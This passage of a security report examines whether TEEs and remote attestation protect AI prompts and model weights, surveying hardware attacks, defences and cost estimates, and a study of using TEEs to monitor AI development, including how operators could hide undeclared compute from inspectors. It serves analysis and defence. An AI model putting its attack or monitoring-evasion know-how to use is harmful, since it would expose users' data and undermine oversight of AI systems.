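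Employees who build the approved software are another risk. If one of them, or an intruder on a developer's computer, adds code that copies the weights, the key service will release the key to the altered software once somebody approves its measurement. A reproducible build would not reveal a malicious change in the source code, so an independent reviewer also has to check it.

If the owner retires a software version because of a security flaw but forgets to remove its measurement from the policy, an attacker can start that version, exploit the flaw and take the weights. For high-risk models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model, and logging every use of the key.

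An owner may want to protect both prompts and weights, but different people need to trust the build for each. If the AI company builds the software alone, it can be confident that the program doesn't leak its weights, but users have no assurance about their prompts. If the cloud host builds it, the AI company has no assurance about its weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend letting every party check both the source code and the build.

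The company OPAQUE has proposed an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for tying model weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, notes that the public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of attestations from real chips. The demonstration can illustrate the rules for releasing a key, but it does not test whether an attacker could get a key with a forged attestation.

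## Which defences would make the known attacks more expensive?

The most practical defence against cheap interposers is to check who controls the server. If a client accepts only machines in known data centres, an attacker can't extract an attestation key at home and use it from there. They have to get into one of those data centres or corrupt someone who works there. Stopping interposers from working at all would require new processors, because no current server chip from Intel or AMD has the necessary defences.

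### Tying a CVM to a data centre

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol that combines the CVM's attestation with a statement from a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which many servers have on the motherboard. The TPM stores hashes of the software that the server started with and signs them with its own key. In DCEA, the data centre's operator certifies the TPM, so the signature shows which operator's data centre the server should be in.

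Asking for both signatures is not enough. A dishonest operator could run the CVM on a server at home and forward the TPM requests to a genuine cloud machine. Both signatures would be valid, but they would come from different computers. DCEA links them as follows:

1. When the server starts, its TPM records hashes of the firmware and the host operating system. An Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology adds hashes of the hypervisor and of a virtual TPM, a program that acts as a TPM for the CVM.
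2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the approved hashes. If anyone starts the server with different host software, the key is unusable.
3. The physical TPM signs a hash of the virtual TPM's public key, which connects that key to the certified chip.
4. The CVM puts a hash of the same public key in its own attestation.
5. The client, which sent a new random number with its request, checks both statements, their certificates, the hash of the key, and whether the software measurements agree.

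The TPM's certificate identifies the machine, which the software measurements cannot do because two servers with the same software produce the same hashes. If the operator forwards the request to another computer, the key in that computer's statement will not match the key in the CVM's attestation.

This version suits a customer who rents a whole server. If the host software is public, it also lets clients reject a modified hypervisor, which would make page-fault and cache attacks harder. An attacker could still look for a flaw in the approved hypervisor. When a cloud company runs the hypervisor itself, it also runs the virtual TPM, so clients have to trust the company to link the two statements honestly.

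The delay is small. Adding the times for a virtual TPM's signature, a TDX attestation on Google Cloud and the comparison gives

$$0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.55 \text{ seconds}$$

On the researchers' server, the TDX attestation alone took about 1.1 seconds, but a client would normally wait once per session, not once per prompt. Limited availability is a bigger problem than this delay. Of the five cloud platforms that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google's fully supported both versions of the protocol. DCEA does not yet work on AMD SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers that record what a CVM loads after launch.

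The proof that DCEA ties the CVM to the certified machine assumes that nobody can forge a chip's signature. TEE.fail breaks that assumption. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could rent a genuine cloud server, get a real TPM statement from it, and attach a forged CVM attestation containing the right hash. To detect this, the client would probably need a record of which processor shares a server with which TPM.

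### Endorsing and listing processors

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. Every SGX or TDX attestation contains an identifier for the platform. A cloud company signs a statement that it owns the platform with that identifier, and the client checks that the identifiers in the statement and the attestation match. An attestation signed with a key that someone extracted from their own server fails this check, because no cloud company has endorsed that server. POE does not cover the hypervisor, as Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) point out in *Mind the Gap*, so it does nothing about side channels.

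Intel published a draft of the format in July 2026. It also offers open-source tools for creating and checking endorsements, according to *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026). Cloud companies still need to adopt them. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, Microsoft's Azure already signs a certificate showing that a CVM runs in its cloud. Google did not sign anything equivalent for the hardware under its CVMs, though it was reportedly working on it. The engineer could start Google's published firmware on a machine at home and get an attestation that looked just like one from Google's data centre. Nobody had announced a counterpart to POE for AMD's chips.

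A stricter client can keep a list of individual processors and refuse all others, as Apple's hardware ledger allows for PCC on Google Cloud. Chuang and colleagues say that several blockchain projects were adopting location checks or such lists after TEE.fail. The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains a shared database of verified hardware. For now, people confirm in person that a provider controls a particular machine. The alliance's specification includes a level based on DCEA and another with continuous monitoring, but neither was running when the Ritual engineer wrote. Checking processors one by one is feasible for a small network but would be slow and expensive for a large AI company's fleet.

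An attacker can respond by targeting an approved machine, either by fitting an interposer inside the data centre or by getting hold of a server after it leaves. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a dishonest data-centre operator could remove an endorsed server, which would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the owner updated its records. The same could happen with a retired server that the owner sold without resetting.

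### Does this just mean trusting the cloud again?

Location checks rely on the operator to vouch for the hardware, although TEEs were supposed to make trusting the operator unnecessary. One reader of the Ritual engineer's post asked whether it meant that TEEs don't work and "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS". The engineer replied that current TEEs fail when an attacker has the physical machine, and that an endorsement shows the machine is in a cloud company's data centre rather than in an attacker's possession. Rezabek and colleagues still treat the provider's host software as hostile. They trust the provider only to protect the building and issue honest certificates, because the damage to its reputation from a physical attack would outweigh anything it could gain.

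The reply is convincing for an AI company that rents its servers. The check rules out physical attacks by the AI company's own staff, remote criminals and anyone with a server at home, unless they have help inside the building. The check is much weaker for a company that owns its data centres, because that company would be endorsing itself. The argument about reputation also holds only if customers would find out. A government could order a provider to help and forbid it to tell anyone, and the Ritual engineer concedes that endorsements do not solve this.

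A cloud company can also attack a CVM less conspicuously than with an interposer. In the BadAML attack, the host puts code in the tables that describe the CVM's virtual hardware, and the CVM's kernel runs that code with access to all of the CVM's memory. Intel's firmware for TDX can include these tables in the measurement, but *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that Google published no signed values for clients to compare the measurement with. Publishing those values would be much cheaper than redesigning a chip.

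### Encryption with counters

Randomised encryption would stop attackers from comparing ciphertexts, and freshness checks would stop DDRop. Client SGX's counters provided both. In outline, the processor stores

$$C = E_K(P, a, n), \qquad M = \text{MAC}(C, a, n)$$

where $P$ is the data, $a$ is its address, $n$ is a counter that goes up with every write, and $M$ is a tag that only the processor can calculate. Because $n$ changes with every write, TEE.fail's dictionary would be useless. If an interposer discards a write, the old $M$ does not match the new value of $n$, so the processor detects the attack.

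The counters take up memory of their own. Suppose each 64-byte line holds eight counters, and further counters protect those lines in the same way. The whole tree then takes up

$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{64} + \frac{1}{512} + \dots = \frac{1}{7}$$

of the size of the memory it protects, or about 143 GB for a terabyte, before counting the tags. Cloud companies would have less memory to sell, and the extra reads needed to check the tree would slow customers' programs.

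Intel's optional cryptographic integrity mode is a compromise with lower overhead. It adds a tag of about 28 bits to each line, so a random change has roughly a 1 in 268 million chance of going unnoticed. Intel stores the tag in space normally used for error correction, which takes no extra memory or bandwidth but leaves less room to correct faults and so makes the memory less reliable. The tag covers the ciphertext and the address but no counter, so an old line with its old tag is still valid and the mode offers no protection against physical replay.

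Microcode cannot add the missing counters to existing chips, because the encryption engine is a fixed circuit between the processor's caches and the memory. A counter design would also need circuits to manage the tree.

Software can randomise some of its own data in the meantime. Intel suggests putting random values in the spare space of a block or combining them with the secret. The program must pick new values for every write, because reusing one random value only makes the attacker's dictionary larger. Randomising data this way uses extra storage and requires developers to change their code, so it suits a signing key better than a whole language model. It also does not stop DDRop from restoring old data.

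### Rejecting a stolen key

A client or auditor can't tell from a forged attestation alone that the key was stolen, but might notice the same processor identifier on too many machines. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public register of virtual TPM keys that would expose duplicates. A thief who used a stolen key on only one server might never attract attention.

Once somebody reports the theft, Intel can revoke the platform's certificate, and clients that download the revocation list will reject the key. The delay before they reject it therefore depends on how long the theft stays secret and how often clients update the list. A client that never checks the list could accept forgeries until the certificate expires.

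Replacing a platform's keys can make an undiscovered key theft less useful. Intel platforms can get new keys after a security update, and Intel runs a service that authenticates a platform when it registers again. A thief who copied only the old key loses access once clients require the update. But an attacker who still has the server can repeat the attack. The Ritual engineer estimates that this takes about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 minutes for WireTap, so frequent key changes would barely slow that attacker down. New keys also do not help with AMD's leaked Milan seeds.

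Intel's tool makes each ownership endorsement valid for five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to use shorter periods. The format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the five years, the endorsement will have two and a half years left on average, compared with about 15 days if it were renewed monthly.

The owner can also factory-reset the platform, which gives it a new identifier that doesn't match the old endorsement. But a thief who had copied the old key, its certificate and the endorsement might still be able to present all three. To prevent that, Intel would have to revoke the certificate, or clients would have to ask the owner which endorsements are current.

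### Protecting the hardware

Tamper detection makes opening a server riskier. Apple uses a tamper switch in its PCC servers, and Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could certify machines outside the cloud if they had tamper-evident cases and kept records of intrusions. An attacker would have to either defeat the sensors or install a device before the case is sealed. That is hard for a technician with only a few minutes, but much easier for the company that installs the sensors.

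According to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026), AMD is building tamper protection into Versal Gen 2, a family of programmable chips, including protection for the back of the chip. The announcement does not cover the EPYC processors that run CVMs. Even on EPYC processors, protecting the silicon would not protect the wires to separate memory modules.

Start-up checks for memory aliases add little overhead and are already in use, and Intel's firmware also confirms that the memory settings are locked. Battering RAM gets past these checks. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDR5's redesigned command bus makes aliasing attacks impractical, but DDRop does not need aliases. An operator could also monitor for slow memory, which might expose TEE.fail's equipment but not DDRop.

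Putting the memory inside the processor package, as GPU makers do, removes the socket where an interposer fits. An attacker would have to open the package and probe far smaller connections without breaking them. But a package has limited space, and the server's owner cannot add or replace memory modules. Attestation keys need very little space, so Intel could probably keep its keys inside the chip in future processors, as AMD does, but prompts in ordinary memory would remain exposed.

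The Trustless TEE Initiative is working on open hardware that would regenerate its key from tiny manufacturing variations instead of storing it. Probing such a chip tends to destroy the key. The Ritual engineer says the signing chip is a four-year programme and a complete TEE is further away.

In the table, "none" means that no available defence stops the attack on the affected hardware once the attacker has the access it requires.

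| Attack | Defence | Available today? | Attacker's likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page-fault and cache attacks, such as TDXRay | Code whose memory accesses do not depend on the prompt; a hypervisor that clients can verify | Partly | Find code that developers missed or a flaw in the approved hypervisor |
| Ciphertext comparison by the hypervisor, such as Heracles | Ciphertext Hiding | On Zen 5, if the hypervisor supports it | Read the ciphertext from the memory bus |
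| SKYFALL and the interconnect attacks | AMD's updates, which clients must require | Mostly; AMD planned further firmware for Mior in December 2026 | Target clients that accept old versions |
| Relay attacks | Attestation tied to the finished connection | Yes, if the service adopts it | Steal an attestation key |
| Forgery with a leaked AMD Milan seed | Refusing Milan chips or listing approved ones | Yes, but only in the client's checks | Target clients that do neither |
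| BadRAM | Alias check at start-up | Yes | Create aliases after start-up |
| Battering RAM | Memory encryption with integrity and freshness | None on the affected DDR4 servers | None needed |
| Forgery with an Intel key from the attacker's own server | Ownership endorsements or approved-processor lists | Partly; few services use them | Attack an approved server |
| TEE.fail on an approved server | Randomised memory encryption | None, except for secrets that software randomises itself | None needed |
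| DDRop, switching on a victim's debug mode | Intel's cryptographic integrity mode | On some Xeon processors | Forge a measurement instead |
| DDRop, forging a measurement on Intel or restoring old data on AMD | Memory encryption with freshness | None | None needed |

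## Does attestation raise the cost of an attack, and for whom?

Attestation makes it much harder for outsiders and individual employees to copy prompts on a large scale without anyone noticing. It is far less of an obstacle to a provider that owns its data centres, or to a state that can give such a provider orders. Its value also depends on the alternative, because a TEE is safer than an ordinary cloud server but less safe than keeping the data on the user's own device.

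### The argument from cost

If the doctor's application used an ordinary AI service, a criminal who stole one administrator's account might be able to copy every prompt on every server. The doctor would see no sign of it. The provider might not notice either, as the breaches of November 2026 showed.

Attestation can close this route if the application checks it and the provider has set up the TEE properly. Besides the stolen account, the criminal then needs a hardware exploit, physical access to a server, or a flaw in the code inside the TEE. Outsiders may be able to read that code and fix the flaw first. These attacks can leave evidence, such as an unplanned shutdown, a strange release in a public log, or one processor's identifier on too many machines.

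Schneier describes the underlying idea as separating who runs a chip from who secures it. A cloud company runs the processor, but Intel or AMD designs its protections, so an attacker who corrupts the cloud company's staff must still get past those protections.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple, makes the cost argument most directly. In a comment quoted in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Glaze calls it a bad idea to treat the host as fully untrusted, because no security layer has ever been completely secure. Glaze describes the purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive", and adds that a cloud company would be foolish to steal from its customers, since one whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions.

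### Putting figures on an attack

The cost of attacking $n$ machines is roughly

$$F + n(A + pL)$$

where $F$ is the cost of developing the exploit and $A$ is the cost of getting access to one machine, including equipment and bribes. The chance that somebody catches the attacker at each machine is $p$, and $L$ is what the attacker then loses.

Suppose $F$ is \$300,000, $A$ is \$20,000, $p$ is 2% and $L$ is \$5 million. These figures are invented. The expected loss per machine, $pL$, is \$100,000. Attacking one machine then costs \$420,000, and attacking 100 machines costs \$12.3 million.

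For comparison, suppose a stolen administrator's account on an ordinary service costs \$50,000 and gives the attacker access to all 100 machines, and the attacker takes the same 2% risk only once. Including that risk, the attack costs \$150,000. With these figures, the TEE makes it 82 times as expensive to attack the whole fleet, but less than three times as expensive to attack one machine.

The price of the interposer hardly affects the total cost, most of which comes from getting into the building and risking arrest. Replacing \$1,000 devices with \$159 ones saves \$84,100 over 100 machines, or 0.7% of the total. Even a \$170,000 analyser would add only 1.4% if the attacker carried it from server to server.

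The exception is an attacker who has the server at home. Nobody guards it, so $A$ is little more than the price of the hardware and $p$ is close to zero. Cheap equipment therefore matters most for networks that let anyone join with their own machine, and for attackers who want to extract a key from a server they bought.

The formula also overstates the cost of a long campaign if the attacker can lose $L$ only once. The chance of getting caught at least once over 100 machines is

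$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 87\%$$

The expected loss is then about \$4.3 million instead of \$10 million, and the total falls to about \$6.6 million. But an attacker with an 87% chance of getting caught would probably not start the attack.

### When one key works everywhere

The calculation changes if the break yields a key that clients accept for any machine, as with the Intel keys that TEE.fail extracted. The attacker needs to break only one machine, so $n$ falls to 1 until Intel revokes the key and clients reject it. The attacker still has to divert traffic to a machine they control. If that costs $D$, the total is

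$$F + A + pL + D$$

An outsider might divert the traffic with a stolen administrator's account, so suppose $D$ is the same \$150,000 as before. For a provider, $D$ is about zero, because it already decides where its traffic goes.

| Invented case | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service: stolen account, 100 machines | \$50,000 + \$100,000 | \$150,000 |
| TEE: separate attack on one machine | \$300,000 + \$120,000 | \$420,000 |
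| TEE: separate attacks on 100 machines | \$300,000 + 100 × \$120,000 | \$12.3 million |
| TEE: outsider with a key from their own server | \$300,000 + \$20,000 + \$150,000 | \$470,000 |
| TEE: provider with a key from its own server | \$300,000 + \$20,000 | \$320,000 |

A reusable key removes most of the benefit, because it lets the outsider attack the whole fleet for \$470,000, about 4% of the cost of separate attacks.

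Revocation adds little to the attacker's cost. If Intel revoked ten keys a year, buying ten more servers would cost only another \$200,000. If clients accept only approved processors, the attacker has to extract the key from one of those, which raises an outsider's total from \$470,000 to \$570,000. This restriction is a bigger obstacle than the extra \$100,000 suggests, because it requires a visit to a guarded data centre, which many attackers can't buy at any price.

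### The chance of catching one person

Random routing makes it expensive to target a particular user. *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption* quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's description of Apple's system, in which each request goes to a different random server. If $k$ of a service's $N$ machines are compromised, the chance that at least one of a user's $m$ requests reaches one of them is

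$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^m$$

Suppose the service has 10,000 machines and the doctor sends 100 requests. One compromised machine gives the attacker about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of them, and ten machines give about 9.5%. The attacker needs 70 machines for an even chance. At the invented prices above, those would cost \$8.7 million, and on average the attacker would see less than one of the doctor's requests.

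The same figures are less reassuring for users as a group. If ten million people each send 100 requests, an attacker who has compromised a single machine reads at least one request from about 99,500 of those people.

The formula also assumes that the attacker doesn't control the routing. Suppose a phone encrypts each request so that any of ten machines could read it, and an attacker who controls the load balancer always picks the compromised machine when it is among the ten. With one compromised machine, the chance of seeing at least one of the doctor's requests then rises from 1% to 9.5%. A stolen attestation key can do more damage, because the attacker can add false machines instead of breaking real ones. An attacker who added 1,000 false machines to the 10,000 genuine ones would almost certainly see at least one of the doctor's requests.

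Apple relies partly on this difficulty, since it requires that nobody be able to target specific users without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system.

### How much more does each attacker pay?

Attestation makes an attack harder by a different amount for each of the five attackers from the start of the report. The table applies to clients that check the attestation and require current firmware.

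| Attacker | On an ordinary service | With attestation | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote criminal | Steals an administrator's account | Needs a flaw in the code inside the TEE, or control of the host and a hardware exploit | Large, unless outsiders can reach such a flaw |
| Rogue administrator | Copies memory or switches on logging | Needs a side channel or an exploit that works on updated machines | Large for copying everything, smaller if the software leaks prompts |
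| Technician | Opens a server or copies its disks | Needs an interposer and control of the host | Large for someone working alone |
| Provider | Changes its own software | Has to forge an attestation or hide a backdoor in a published release | Small in money, possibly large in risk |
| State that can compel the provider | Demands stored chats | Has to order an attack on future prompts | Depends on what it can order, and from whom |

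For a remote criminal, the difficulty of an attack depends mostly on the quality of the software. An intruder who gets into the inference server through an ordinary flaw, as at NEAR AI, bypasses the hardware's protections and may find the attack no harder than it would be without attestation.

A rogue administrator already controls the hypervisor, so $A$ is close to zero for a side-channel attack. $F$ falls once researchers publish a method such as TDXRay. An AI company may therefore raise this attacker's costs more by fixing its tokeniser than by buying newer processors.

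The provider is harder to deter because it already has access to the servers and can easily afford the \$320,000 in the example. Tech Policy Press' *Can Bots Read Your Encrypted Messages?* points out that people often treat AI assistants as personal tools, although companies own them and control access to the data. The main remaining deterrent is $pL$, the risk that customers find out.

Attestation can increase the risk that a company's secret logging is exposed, because more people have to know about it. On an ordinary service, three engineers might be able to switch it on. Forging attestations could also involve hardware specialists, data-centre staff and whoever keeps the list of approved machines. If each person had a 1% chance of exposing the scheme (an invented figure), the chance of exposure would be about 3% with three people and 26% with 30. But a company might manage with a small,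 loyal team, especially now that researchers have published much of the method.

A state may be able to avoid a conspicuous physical attack. The Ritual engineer contrasts "loud" attacks, such as fitting an interposer in a large cloud company's data centre, with quiet ones, such as a secret legal order. Fitting the interposer means getting past guards and fingerprint checks and leaves witnesses, while the order might involve only a few lawyers and engineers. The engineer's example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that usually comes with a gag order. The government issued more than 11,000 in 2023.

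The example overstates what these letters can do. US law limits them to subscriber and billing records, not the contents of conversations. A state that wanted the patient's history would need a stronger power, such as a secret court order. The general point still holds, because other orders can also come with a ban on telling the customer.

Confidential inference still makes the state's task harder in one respect. An ordinary provider that stores chats can hand over years of them. A service that deletes each request after answering has no old chats to hand over, so the state would have to make the provider attack its own system and then wait for new prompts. Deletion provides this protection, and attestation lets outsiders check that the software deletes the data.

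The state might also pressure the chip maker. The Ritual engineer suspects that Intel and AMD keep the secret keys of every processor they ship, but admits that this is speculation. The state may not need those keys, because anyone able to certify a hardware key can in principle create valid attestations without having the chip, as Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. A state that can compel both the chip maker and the provider could therefore get a false attestation and the provider's traffic. If the two companies are in different countries, the state would need help from abroad or a technical attack.

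Spreading a service across several countries does not necessarily help. The Ritual engineer explains that it makes results harder to falsify but secrets easier to steal. Suppose three operators each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt. If all three run the same calculation and users compare the answers, a false result escapes notice only if all three are corrupt:

$$0.1^3 = 0.1\%$$

But if all three hold the same patient's history, one corrupt operator is enough to leak it:

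$$1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$$

Splitting the data so that no operator holds all of it would solve this, but computing on split data is slower and needs much more network traffic.

### When the operator is the suspect

Proposals to monitor AI development would demand more of TEEs. An international agreement might restrict which models companies can train or run, and inspectors would need to check compliance without reading everyone's conversations. During a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Gloria Z examined whether TEEs could do this. The conclusions are Gloria Z's own and not necessarily MIRI's.

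The proposal builds on confidential inference. The approved software would run each request through safety filters, record which model ran and how much computing power it used, and add a summary to a log that nobody can secretly alter. An inspector would check the attestation much as the doctor's application does. The user's text would stay private, but the inspector could confirm that the software followed the rules.

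The inspector also needs to know that the operator has declared all its computing, and the attestation of one CVM cannot show this. The hypervisor could start a second CVM on the same machine with a forbidden model and no monitoring. TEEs isolate the two CVMs from each other, so the first would not detect the second.

A small undeclared share could be enough. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations per second, that secretly uses 1% of its capacity. It would reach $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, after

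$$\frac{10^{24}}{100 \times 10^{15}} = 10^7 \text{ seconds} \approx 116 \text{ days}$$

The operator, or the state behind it, also has the hardware. Gloria Z calls key extraction "relatively low-hanging fruit" in this setting. In the cost formula, $A$ and $D$ are close to zero and a state can easily afford $F$, so deterrence depends almost entirely on the chance of discovery and the penalty. States would probably also find it unacceptable to rely on chip makers based in a rival country.

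Gloria Z suggests raising the chance of discovery with evidence from outside the TEE. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use and network traffic, since training and inference have different patterns. They could also have a GPU run a quick calculation with the declared model's weights, which it could not finish in time if something else filled its memory, or repeat randomly chosen calculations. A cheating operator would have to make all this evidence agree. None of these methods yet gives a tight limit on undeclared computing, and Gloria Z lists this among the problems with no settled design.

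Cryptographic proofs could reduce dependence on chip makers. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Gloria Z wrote in June 2026 that such proofs slow inference by several orders of magnitude. By November the overhead had come down to 70 to 95 times in Anthropic's open-source prototype, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

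At that rate, proving a random 1% of answers would add roughly 70% to 95% to the total computing bill. If the operator substituted another model for 300 answers and could not predict which answers it would have to prove, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. Such proofs would be expensive but conceivable for a treaty. They would not reveal a second, undeclared system or hide a prompt from a provider that runs the model on ordinary servers.

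Gloria Z considers the security problems of TEEs "numerous and fixable" and hopes that commercial demand for private AI will pay for many of the fixes. The same essay gives a good reason to doubt this: a company gains little from making its product withstand a hostile state. For now, inspectors could use attestation as one source of evidence, but treating it as proof of compliance would be dangerous.

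### Compared with what?

Some of the disagreement about TEEs arises because people compare them with different things. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) use end-to-end encrypted messaging as their baseline. It helps provide "mathematical guarantees" that the company running the app cannot read messages. They are less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the phone, but question whether TEEs solve the privacy problem once messages go to a company's server.

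An attacker will choose the cheapest route. Let $C_{\text{phone}}$ be the cost of getting a message from one of the phones in a conversation, and $C_{\text{TEE}}$ the cost of getting it from the AI service. Adding AI to an encrypted chat changes the attacker's cost from $C_{\text{phone}}$ to

$$\min(C_{\text{phone}},\ C_{\text{TEE}})$$

which can never be higher than before. EFF is right that a TEE can't make an encrypted chat safer by giving the message another place to leak. But for a doctor who would otherwise use an ordinary AI service, the TEE replaces a cheap route with a more expensive one. Both conclusions can be correct because the alternatives differ.

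*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article of the same name for the American Civil Liberties Union, says that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta. It recommends running the AI on the user's own equipment. Running it locally is the best answer when a small model is enough, but it doesn't help someone who needs a model too large for a phone or laptop.

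ANSSI calls confidential computing "significant defence-in-depth", though not enough against a hostile administrator, and advises treating a provider's "confidential service" with as much caution as the ordinary version. It adds that no certification under Common Criteria, an international security evaluation standard, yet covers this use of TEEs. ANSSI's advice is sensible for a ministry deciding where to put its secrets, but less useful for choosing between two AI services when the data will go to one of them anyway, since by ANSSI's own account the confidential one should be harder to attack.

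Security engineer Ryan Hurst reaches a similar view on the blog Unmitigated Risk, based on the technology's history. Intel designed SGX for desktop computers, for uses like copy protection, where a successful attacker might gain one film. Cloud companies then used it on servers where customers share hardware and an attacker could steal model weights worth billions. Hurst still calls confidential computing a significant improvement against curious administrators and software break-ins. Against well-resourced attackers with physical access or side-channel expertise, he calls it "a partial mitigation, not an absolute guarantee".

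The TEE.fail researchers are more concerned about systems that rely on attestation alone. In their earlier work on WireTap, which Chuang and colleagues extended to newer memory, they recommended that networks stop accepting arbitrary newcomers as trusted machines. If a network controls who can join, an attacker needs more than a valid signature to get in.

Miller instead values TEEs because they can let outside auditors test a provider's promise not to keep prompts. Even if the hardware isn't perfect, this can make the provider more likely to get caught breaking it, provided that the provider actually uses the TEE and somebody examines the evidence.

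### False confidence

A safer service could do more harm if its customers misunderstood the guarantee and shared data they would otherwise keep to themselves. To take invented figures, if attestation cut the yearly chance of a breach from 5% to 1% but users sent ten times as much sensitive data, the expected amount of exposed data would double, because 1% of ten is twice 5% of one.

Even expert guidance can mislead readers about TEEs and attestation. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a guide to securing AI systems, lists both among the available protections. It quotes Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, as saying that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". It doesn't correct this statement, although BadRAM had already broken SEV-SNP's attestation with about \$10 of equipment. It also describes attestation as assurance about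 properties such as a model's fairness and robustness, which a processor's signature does not establish.

Checking attestations is also difficult. Hurst cites a survey by the research firm IDC in which 84% of respondents named it as their main challenge. If an organisation buys a confidential service but skips the check, the provider could send the organisation's data to an ordinary server without the organisation knowing.

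These are good reasons to describe TEEs accurately and to build the checks into the software people already use, but weaker reasons to remove the protection. A company could say that its service makes prompts harder for its staff and intruders to read, and name the attackers it cannot stop, instead of saying nobody can ever read them.

### More code to trust

TEEs are meant to shrink the TCB by removing the host from it, but they also add firmware, attestation software, key services and sometimes relays, all of which can have flaws. ANSSI warns that software inside a CVM has to defend itself against the host, although most operating systems were designed to trust the hardware and its devices. Frameworks that run a whole application inside an enclave can also cancel the benefit of the enclave's smaller TCB.

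Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) supports this concern. The reviewers found several flaws that broke the privacy Meta had promised, and Meta fixed them all. The reviewers warn that any unmeasured input or missing check can become a vulnerability. Gloria Z thinks such gaps are perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail, because an attacker can change a setting to alter what the program does without altering its measurement.

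But most of these flaws would only leave the user trusting the provider, as with an ordinary service. The extra code makes things worse than that if it gives outsiders a new way in or hides an intruder from the people defending the service. The second problem could be serious, because a provider that can't log in to its servers or record prompts may also find it harder to see what an attacker is doing there, which would lower $p$ for anyone who gets inside the TEE. Apple's audited list of permitted log entries is one way to keep some visibility without recording users' data.

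### Cheaper software flaws

AI tools may reduce the work needed to find flaws in the code inside a TEE. Miller connects the recent attacks on inference providers with a wave of AI-assisted exploits. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes how zkSecurity, the company that reviewed dstack, used its AI auditor to scan OpenVM, open-source software for proving that a computation is correct. The auditor found a critical flaw in an OpenVM library that would let a dishonest user forge a cryptographic check. It also wrote a small demonstration of the attack, so the team needed only a quick look to decide that the flaw was worth reporting.

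Making flaws cheaper to find matters more for remote attacks than for physical ones. In the earlier example, reducing $F$ from \$300,000 to \$3,000 lowers the cost of physically attacking 100 machines by only 2.4%, because the attacker still has to reach each one. But if every server runs the same software, an attacker can exploit a remote flaw on all of them without visiting any, so $F$ may be most of the cost.

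Defenders have the same tools. *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how Trail of Bits used AI agents for six months to build analysis tools for Miden VM, another system for proving computations. These analysis tools found security problems, including one that could have let an attacker forge signatures and steal users' funds. The work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of Miden's core library are correct. Such a proof can rule out a class of mistakes in the code it covers, whereas an ordinary review may find only some of them.

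Both examples concern cryptographic software, which is smaller and more precisely specified than an inference server. An AI company can still scan each new version of its code before attackers see it, but it loses that advantage if it is slow to act on what it finds. NEAR AI had months to add a missing password after a volunteer pointed out that it was missing, and cheaper tools will leave providers less time for such repairs.
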